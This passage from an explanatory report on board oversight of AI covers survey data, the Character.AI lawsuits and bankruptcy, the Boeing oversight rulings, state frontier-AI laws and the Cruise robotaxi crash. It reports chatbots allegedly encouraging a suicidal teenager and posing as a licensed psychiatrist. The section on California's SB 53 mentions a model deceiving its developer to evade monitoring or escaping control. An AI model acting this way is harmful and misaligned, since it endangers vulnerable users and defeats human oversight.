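| How bad news travels | What complaints did you receive last quarter? | There were 41. Three were serious, and the letters are in your papers. | There was nothing material to report. |
| Whether the company is able to run it | Who here can explain a wrong decision? | Two of our engineers can trace most of them. For the rest we depend on the supplier. | Our supplier is the market leader. |

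The good answers contain a number, a name or a date that a director can check at the next meeting. "We don't know yet" can also be a good answer if it comes with a date for finding out. The evasive answers might all be true. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, warns that "continuous monitoring" is not real oversight unless specific events trigger a person to step in. "Nothing material" is harder to recognise as evasive, because accountants call something material when it is large enough to influence a reader of the accounts, and an injury to one customer may never be that large.

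According to the same magazine, some boards ask a good opening question but don't follow up. A director who hears about continuous monitoring could ask when someone last intervened, and why.

### How many boards ask

NACD's 2025 figures come from 211 respondents, 146 from public companies and 65 from private ones. The table combines the results of its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) and *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025).

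| What the board has done | Public | Private | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for the whole board to discuss AI | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Assessed the risks of AI | 49% | 43% | 47% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Added AI to committee charters | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Checked where the company uses AI | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Made an AI education plan for directors | 18% | 14% | 17% |
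| Approved an annual AI budget | 9% | 17% | 11% |
| Set metrics for managers' reports | 6% | 15% | 9% |

EqualAI compares the 62% with NACD's 28% for 2023, but the questions were different. In 2023 NACD asked directors whether AI was a regular feature of their conversations, while the 62% could include boards that had discussed AI only once.

Figures are lower in surveys of how often boards discuss AI. In January and February 2025, Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and executives (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025, *Governance of AI*). AI was on the agenda at every meeting for 17% of their boards and not yet on the agenda for 31%, down from 45% in the previous survey. Two-thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. In the last quarter of 2025, 26% of the 772 directors and executives in Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) said their boards discussed AI at every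 meeting. The samples differ, so the gap between 17% and 26% may not reflect growth.

NACD (2026) has since surveyed 192 people who serve on or support public company boards. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) reported in July that fewer than half of the boards had reviewed how AI and other new technologies would affect the company's workforce plans. A companion NACD analysis found a gap between how boards discuss risk and the information they need to judge it.

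### Does asking improve results?

Companies whose boards pay attention to AI report better results, but the evidence doesn't show that the attention caused them. In Protiviti's survey, 63% of the organisations that saw high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, against 13% of those that saw low returns. But respondents rated their own returns, and a board may talk about AI more often because the company is already making money from it. In a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries, cited by A&O Shearman, only 11% of the organisations were turning AI into measurable results at scale. Over 80% of that group said they had the governance to manage AI risk, but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other 89%. Protiviti, KPMG and A&O Shearman also all sell advice to companies.

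Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* compares the financial results of companies with and without digitally savvy boards. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 large American companies for words such as "AI". They called a board savvy if at least three directors qualified, because their 2019 study had found no financial advantage in having one or two. One chair recalled, "When we had two, they talked mostly to each other". The 26% of companies with savvy boards earned a return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' money) 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the others were 3.8 points below theirs.

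That is a large gap, but successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors, and the savvy companies were also much bigger. The result also depends on the choice of keywords. When the researchers reused their 2019 list, 72% of boards qualified and the advantage disappeared. It returned when they switched to newer terms. They conclude that directors must keep up with technology, but an equally good explanation is that the newest words tend to appear in the biographies of directors at companies that are already doing well. None of these studies measured harm to customers or the public, so none tests whether a board's questions prevent it.

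### Character.AI from launch to bankruptcy

Character.AI's chatbots imitate celebrities, historical figures and fictional characters. Former Google engineers founded the company almost five years before its bankruptcy, and it reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023, according to Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In August 2024, Google hired many of the company's researchers and executives, including co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google also agreed to a $2 billion licence fee, which helped buy out early investors, according to OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024).

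In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him and that Character.AI had neither alerted his family nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other families later sued too. One complaint accused the defendants of marketing the product to children with a "safe for kids rating", according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

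Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to the lawsuits and to pressure from regulators. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, praised the company for taking responsibility in a way he had not seen in 30 years of litigation. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*), so no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

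Kentucky then became the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). CBS News reported that Pennsylvania followed in May, alleging that a chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

Character.ai was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. It blamed a combination of legal, regulatory and operational problems, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, had won the auction for the app and business with $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of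 the technology. A judge still has to approve both deals, at a hearing due to begin on 7 December.

### Which questions would have exposed the danger

News reports of the case describe the product and the lawsuits but not the board's meetings, so the discussion below evaluates the guide's questions rather than the directors' conduct.

Directors asking about strategy would probably have found nothing wrong in 2023, when the company had a new kind of product and was growing fast. By 2026 active users were spending an average of 120 minutes a day on the platform, according to a court filing by a coalition of states that Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) describes. A director looking for a successful product would have welcomed that figure, but one looking for people at risk would have wanted to know who spends two hours a day with an imaginary companion,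 and how old they are.

The company's own records could have supplied much of the answer. Over 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts belonged to people who gave an age under 18 when they registered, and other children may have lied about their age. The states also say the stored chats include users disclosing self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. These figures are from 2026, and the equivalents for 2023 are unknown. But NACD's September 2023 guide already described assessing a model's impact before and during development as typical, so a director could have asked for that assessment a year before Garcia sued.

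Such chats, if found, would have shown the board that children in danger were confiding in the product. They would not have proved that the chatbots made anyone worse, since some teenagers are in distress whatever app they use. Managers might have answered that the characters were only entertainment. The useful follow-up question was whether anyone had tested how a chatbot responds when a child mentions suicide, and the board could have asked to read the results.

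The directors could have shortened the delay by asking in advance what would make the company stop. Suppose they had agreed to suspend open-ended chat for minors, pending an investigation, if a credible report linked the product to a child's death. Garcia's lawsuit would have triggered that rule in October 2024, if no earlier report had. The company's own deadline for ending those chats was 25 November 2025, 13 months later.

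EqualAI's question about phasing out a system would have exposed a different danger, the sale of users' chats. Character.AI's privacy policy allowed it to disclose chat transcripts in a sale, and the purchase contract listed the content of conversations among the assets, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). The states object that the contract does not oblige the buyer to honour the old privacy policies or deletion requests after the sale. The company replies in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that it is not selling user data to a data buyer, that the chats move so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. At any time since the company began storing chats, a director could have asked what would happen to them if it failed.

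Several popular questions would have been useless to a company whose only product is an AI chatbot. It doesn't need an inventory because it already knows it uses AI, and its board presumably discusses AI at every meeting.

### Harm to outsiders and box-ticking

The lists cover harm to the company more than harm the company does to others. The 2025 NACD guide suggests 11 performance indicators, including the share of pilots that reach full use, spending on suppliers and employee engagement scores. None counts complaints, injuries or wrong decisions about customers. Character.AI could have reported good figures on most of these indicators while its users came to harm.

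The lists' defenders can point to NACD's 2023 guide, which asks companies to "reduce harm to the greatest extent possible to all stakeholders", and to EqualAI's policy on assessing effects on society. They can also argue that harm to outsiders eventually hurts the company through lawsuits, so a board that protects the company will protect the public too. Character.AI's bankruptcy gives that argument some support, but Google's fee helped early investors to leave in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. People who can sell before the harm affects the accounts, which may take years, have little financial reason to prevent it. The criticism is therefore fair for the 2025 guide but less so for EqualAI's playbook. A board could fix much of the problem by adding one line to its regular report on how many people the product may have hurt and how badly.

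The other criticism is that boards can go through the questions without learning anything. In the Columbia post, Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, calls this "vibe governance", where the company has a policy, a framework, staff training and a tool, but nobody can say who is responsible for the outcome or show that the controls work. NACD's figures suggest that the problem is common. Of the 211 boards, 69 had adopted an AI governance framework but only 19 had set metrics for managers' reports, so at least 50 had a framework without such metrics. Legal advice may add to the problem, because a board worried about how its minutes will look in court has a reason to record many questions without pressing for answers.

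A list of questions at least gets a board started. About four in five of the boards that NACD surveyed had not checked where their company uses AI, and even a mechanical inventory would be progress for them. But the benefit shrinks as managers learn which answers satisfy the board. Directors can make answers harder to rehearse by picking one system without notice at each meeting and asking to see its last test, its worst complaint, and the record of the last time someone switched it off.

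## The Boeing ruling: what the law requires of directors

Directors who never ask such questions can be sued. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the rulings of its Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, bind their directors wherever they work. The court's judges are much more willing to forgive a bad decision than a failure to find out what was happening in the company.

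### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted in good faith, informed themselves and believed that their decision was good for the company. Shareholders who challenge the decision have to disprove one of those things. If they can't, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise.

Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination* describes a recent example. The directors of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with about $8 billion in annual revenue, suspended and then fired the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who had resisted the board's oversight for years. Demoulas said they had acted in bad faith to please his three sisters, who were also owners. The court held that he had to prove this and had not done so.

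The rule leaves boards free to take risks. Zillow's directors could approve a home-buying business that lost roughly $500 million and still meet their duties, as long as they had informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain.

Directors who don't inform themselves lose the protection. In 1980 the board of Trans Union, which leased railway cars, agreed to sell the company after a 20-minute talk from the chief executive, without a valuation study. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the directors had been grossly negligent. The state's lawmakers then allowed companies to promise that directors would not pay damages for carelessness, and most large companies did. No company can make that promise about bad faith, so shareholders who want money from directors usually have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

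### From Caremark to McDonald's

The duty of oversight covers harm that did not result from a decision by the directors. It dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for letting it happen. The Court of Chancery approved a settlement that gave the shareholders no money, because the directors would probably have won. But the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting lawbreaking to them.

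In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court turned Allen's remarks into a test. Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Akin Gump, a law firm, explains that the court placed this duty under the duty of loyalty because breaching it requires bad faith. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won because the bank had a compliance programme, even though it had missed the problem.

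In these "derivative" suits, shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholders must first ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that too many directors could not consider the request impartially, usually because those directors would probably be liable. Many suits fail at this step, before anyone testifies.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that step easier to pass. In 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries carried listeria and killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must report on it. Blue Bell argued that it followed government food rules and that managers told the board about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this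 defence because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it.

The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described it as the first oversight trial to finish and the directors as very likely to win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had troubled the court. Meta's shareholders took an $8 billion claim against its directors to trial in July 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the two sides settled on the second day. Shareholders have therefore gained more from settlements and board reforms than from verdicts.

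In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused David Fairhurst, its head of human resources, of sexually harassing employees and ignoring signs that such harassment was widespread. The court held that officers must watch for warnings in their own areas and report them upward. A chief safety officer at an AI company would owe that duty for safety risks. Weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

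### What Boeing's board did not know

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. A faulty reading also triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and that plane crashed too. The crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and Boeing's shareholders sued.

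Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery took the shareholders' allegations as true in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), as judges must when deciding whether to dismiss a case. The shareholders alleged that the board had no reliable way of learning whether Boeing's planes were safe. No committee was responsible for safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The full board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and did not require managers to report on it. The board heard about safety when managers chose to raise it, and what they said was mostly favourable. Employees who worried about a design had no route to the board.

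Managers knew about problems that the directors never heard about. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on unexpectedly, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight.

The board's conduct after the Lion Air crash also counted against it. The directors' first call about the crash took place almost four weeks later, and attendance was optional. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told them the plane was safe, and they treated the crash largely as a publicity and legal problem. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. The Ethiopian plane crashed the following month. Zurn held that the first crash was a warning about the software that the board should have heeded but ignored.

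Bad faith requires that directors knew they were falling short. Zurn inferred that knowledge partly from what David Calhoun, then the lead director, had told journalists about how quickly and seriously the board had responded to the crashes. The board's records did not support his account. Zurn reasoned that directors who could describe what a careful board would have done must have known they had not done it. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification*, the directors objected that the court had ruled on a partial record. They said they were confident that the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, would support their case.

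The two sides settled in November 2021, so no court ever decided whether the directors had broken their duty. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The company agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the roles of chief executive and chair. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, placed the ruling in a series of cases in which judges found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster.

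### The second Boeing case

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet above Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They did not record the removal, and nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. The case came before Zurn again, who dismissed it on 13 August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The table compares what the board had in place before each disaster.

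| | Before the 2018 and 2019 crashes | Before the 2024 blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for safety | None | Met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Safety on the full board's agenda | Not regularly | At every meeting |
| Reports from managers | When managers chose to send them | Regular reports on risks, incidents and repairs |
| News of a serious incident | No set procedure | Within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable |
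| Employees' safety complaints | No route to the board | Regular updates on the reporting system |
| Court's decision | Claim against directors could proceed | Claim dismissed |

The shareholders argued that the reports were warnings. Managers had told the board about inexperienced workers, defective parts from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and gaps in manufacturing records, and all three contributed to the missing bolts. Zurn answered that these were general risks of building aircraft, that managers had reported their efforts to reduce them, and that none of the reports revealed a continuing violation of law or a looming disaster. The directors had also acted. In October 2023 they approved a $100 million investment in Spirit. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reports that they had also agreed to slow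 production for the sake of quality.

If judges treated thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, boards would have a reason to ask for less of it. That argument is persuasive, but the ruling also shows how little the duty guarantees. A board can meet its legal duty in full while factory workers fail to install bolts. After the blowout, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, identified 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules at Boeing and Spirit. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* interprets the ruling as a retreat from earlier cases.

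Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes from the ruling that boards should make someone clearly responsible for each mission-critical risk, have a procedure for passing on bad news and fixing its causes, and keep a record, made at the time, of how the directors responded.

### Which AI risks are "mission critical"

Delaware's judges have never defined "mission critical" exactly. The cases suggest that a failure must threaten the company's central business and will usually involve a danger to customers that the law already regulates. Listeria at Blue Bell met both conditions, as did unsafe aircraft at Boeing. In 2019, a Delaware court let a claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a company that had staked its future on one cancer drug. The danger there was that managers were exaggerating the results of a clinical trial.

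The second condition matters because judges treat business risk and legal risk differently. "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white," Zurn wrote, quoting an earlier case. After Citigroup lost heavily on American mortgages, shareholders claimed the directors had ignored warnings about the housing market. In 2009 the court dismissed most of their case, including the oversight claims. In 2022 it dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The judge held that how much to spend on stopping criminals is a business judgment unless a law requires particular precautions. He noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk.

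Under the SolarWinds reasoning, a board that spent little on stopping terrorists from misusing its AI model might not be liable if no law required safeguards.

The first condition is easy to meet for a company whose product is an AI system. A company like Character.AI has one product, and a pattern of harm to children could destroy the company. The second condition is harder to meet. In 2023 very little law governed how a chatbot should respond to a child who mentions suicide, so a judge might have called the danger a business risk. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Directors who have never asked whether their company has one are now more exposed to liability than in 2023.

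Most companies use AI but don't build it, so the risk that matters for them lies in the work AI now does. If a furniture retailer's chatbot gives customers the wrong delivery date, the mistake doesn't endanger the company or anyone's safety. But the payroll company that considered replacing the work of 82 clerks exists to pay people correctly and deduct the right tax. If an AI system does that work, its accuracy is mission critical, even though the company has never built an AI model. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) says directors have a duty to set up and monitor AI governance, "particularly when AI represents a mission-critical risk to the business".

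In a harder example from Mondaq, an AI tool drafts a chief executive's answers for a call with investors and misstates the company's compliance with disclosure rules. The mistake involves the law, but a single unchecked answer is far from the "sustained or systematic failure" that liability requires. Directors would be more likely to be liable if they learned that such mistakes happened every quarter and did nothing.

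A warning also has to match the harm. Suppose the board of an AI developer receives reports that its model invents legal citations, and the model later helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. Those reports would not help shareholders who sued the directors. If testers had told the board that the safeguards against hacking failed half the time, and the directors approved the release without asking for a repair, the shareholders would have a strong claim. If the directors had delayed the release and paid for a repair that failed, the directors would probably win.

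### Lawsuits over AI

No court is known to have held a director liable for failing to oversee AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk. In the closest case, a shareholder of a telecommunications company sued, alleging that its directors had failed to stop its parent company from pooling customers' data to train AI. Law360 (2024) reported that the court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to act would have been futile.

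Two shareholder suits filed in 2026 in federal courts outside Delaware concern how companies developed their AI products. According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, a shareholder of the software company Adobe sued its former chairman and chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, and 13 other current and former officers and directors in April. In June, a Microsoft shareholder sued 14 of the company's directors and officers. Authors and publishers had already accused Microsoft of copying their work without permission to train AI models. The shareholder alleges that the directors knowingly allowed the copying and hid problems with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

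The complaint against Microsoft's board alleges that the board "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI strategy. In the second Boeing case, regular reports protected the directors. They would not protect directors who relied on them to approve something they knew was illegal, because the business judgment rule doesn't cover deliberate lawbreaking, however profitable. The shareholder will have difficulty showing that Microsoft's directors knew they were approving something illegal. Companies and copyright owners still dispute when training on copyrighted work is lawful, and a director who honestly believed that it was lawful has not acted in bad faith.

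Even an unsuccessful suit costs money, and companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover the cost. The D&O Diary reports that several insurers have written exclusions for AI claims, though strong competition makes them hard to impose for now. A board could ask at each renewal whether its policy still covers claims about AI.

### State laws for frontier developers

Oversight claims are strongest when directors ignore a clear legal obligation. Until recently, developers of frontier models had few such obligations concerning catastrophe, but three American states have now created some.

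California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the number at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

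SB 53's threshold is far lower than the one million deaths or $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues used in their survey of experts, so a 1% chance of "catastrophe" under the law is a much weaker claim than a 1% chance under their definition. The law also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, whereas an oversight suit is about a fall in the company's value.

Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical incident even if nobody is injured, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the catastrophic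 risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a particular director, the company does not have to share that report with the accused. Directors of these companies can no longer count on the defence that no engineer's complaint had reached them, as Boeing's directors could say before 2018.

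New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered harm to 100 or more people, but later amendments aligned its definition of catastrophic risk with California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

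Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit gives directors an account of the company's safety work from someone other than the managers who do it. But an audit doesn't settle whether the safety framework is strict enough, because each developer writes its own.

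A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's sales for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times more. The laws may influence developers more through directors' duty of oversight. Under Delaware law, directors may weigh a business risk against profit, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law for profit. Once a statute requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, a board that hears from an auditor or an employee that managers are skipping the required tests has a duty to act. No court has yet applied the Delaware cases to these laws, so this duty is an inference from how judges treated food and aircraft safety.

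Federal regulators rely on older powers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A published safety promise that a company doesn't keep could count as deceptive, so directors have a reason to check that their company's public safety statements match what its engineers do.

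### Duties to shareholders and harm to everyone else

The duty of oversight protects the company, and only shareholders can normally enforce it. The $237.5 million settlement in the first Boeing case went to Boeing, not to the families of the 346 people who died. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, those deaths represent a loss of almost $3.5 billion, nearly 15 times the settlement. The families had to rely on other lawsuits and on prosecutors. Boeing agreed with the Department of Justice in 2021 to pay more than $2 billion in compensation, and in 2025 to pay the families another $444.5 million.

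Harm to outsiders therefore counts in an oversight case only to the extent that the company loses money from it through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. This works tolerably for aircraft, because investigators can usually trace a crash to its cause and the manufacturer is rich enough to pay. It works badly if nobody can trace the harm to a particular AI model, or if the damage exceeds what the company is worth. After a disaster that bankrupted the company, a successful oversight suit would bring money mainly to its creditors. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards cannot deter anyone from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

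Companies can also choose another state's law. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) described Nevada and Texas as Delaware's competitors. Frank Favia, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said in the article that a ruling against Blue Bell's directors could hurt Delaware's ability to compete. A state that wants to keep its companies has some reason not to make directors' duties much stricter.

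A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding document, such as developing AI safely. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Suppose a board could release a model now and earn an extra $100 million, or wait six months for better safeguards that would mostly protect strangers. Directors of an ordinary company would need to argue that waiting served shareholders in the long run, for example by protecting the company's reputation, while directors of a public benefit corporation could also count protecting the strangers as a legitimate reason in itself.

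However, directors owe those strangers no duty that they can enforce in court. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A court will normally uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and decided something that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors who released the model immediately would probably meet that standard too. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, and it needs no outside auditor unless its own rules require one.

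OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and each has added controls that the statute does not require. A Delaware company can easily drop the status, because it needs only a board proposal and the approval of a majority of the voting shares. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation and gave up the status in 2024.

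## General Motors and Cruise: closing a robotaxi business

General Motors (GM), the American carmaker, spent eight years funding self-driving cars. In 2016 it bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up that planned to run fleets of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, and in 2023 it still owned about 79% of the company. Much of the promised benefit would have gone to people outside GM, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and a computer doesn't drink, text or fall asleep.

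### The promise and the money

GM told investors in its annual report for 2022 that self-driving vehicles could "help save lives, reshape our cities and reduce emissions". It said Cruise aimed to deliver its service as soon as possible, but safety would remain "the gating metric" as the fleet grew. GM's leaders had said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030.

By the end of 2024, Cruise had made operating losses of more than $10 billion and earned less than $500 million in revenue over eight years, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. That revenue was less than 1% of the amount forecast for 2030 alone. Silicon UK, using company filings, put GM's own investment at $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put it at more than $10 billion. The figures probably differ because only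 the larger one counts the money GM spent covering Cruise's losses as investment.

Cruise's safety record was weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Until October 2023 its cars had not injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Cruise's rival Waymo operates would be expected to have about 1.7 crashes that injured pedestrians over that distance. Drivers no safer than average would therefore have had a clean record by chance almost one time in five.

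Regulators still let the service grow. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour (CPUC, 2023). City officials had complained that robotaxis blocked traffic and emergency crews. A week after the approval, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, injuring the car's passenger, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to scale back. GM's directors could have followed this in the newspapers and asked what result would close the "gate".

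### What the car did

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi struck her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

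Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car dragged the woman because its software misclassified the collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could see only her raised leg, so the software registered a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the road after a side impact but to stay still after a frontal one. Because of a map error, the software also failed to register that the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software never recognised them as a person's. The car stopped only because her body was making the wheels slip, and could otherwise have driven up to 100 feet.

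Exponent found no broken part and no software fault. The designers had simply not prepared the car for a person underneath it.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used Exponent's own timeline to argue that the car would have missed her if it had braked when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also points out that the car sped up from about 5 to 13 miles per hour while she was walking across its lane, although California law tells drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. The dragging is not in dispute, as Exponent accepted that an attentive human would have got out to look.

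By the next afternoon, Cruise's engineers had explained the dragging to its leaders and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The fleet drove for about three more weeks with the same collision software. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 vehicles and said that its new software would have kept the car still.

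### What Cruise told the regulators

Most of what the public knows about Cruise's response comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people.

Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives became preoccupied with correcting them. At 6 a.m. on 3 October, more than 100 employees joined a meeting that discussed the dragging. Senior leaders then decided not to update the company's public statement. Staff continued into the afternoon to show reporters a video that ended at the impact and to tell them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately".

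That morning Cruise also briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Preparation notes described the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly", but the plan was to play the full video and wait for questions. The engineer playing it had a poor internet connection at home, the picture failed, and nobody described what the regulators had missed. An hour later Cruise tried the same approach with the DMV, whose officials insist that the video they saw ended at the first stop. After that meeting, at least one Cruise employee was relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

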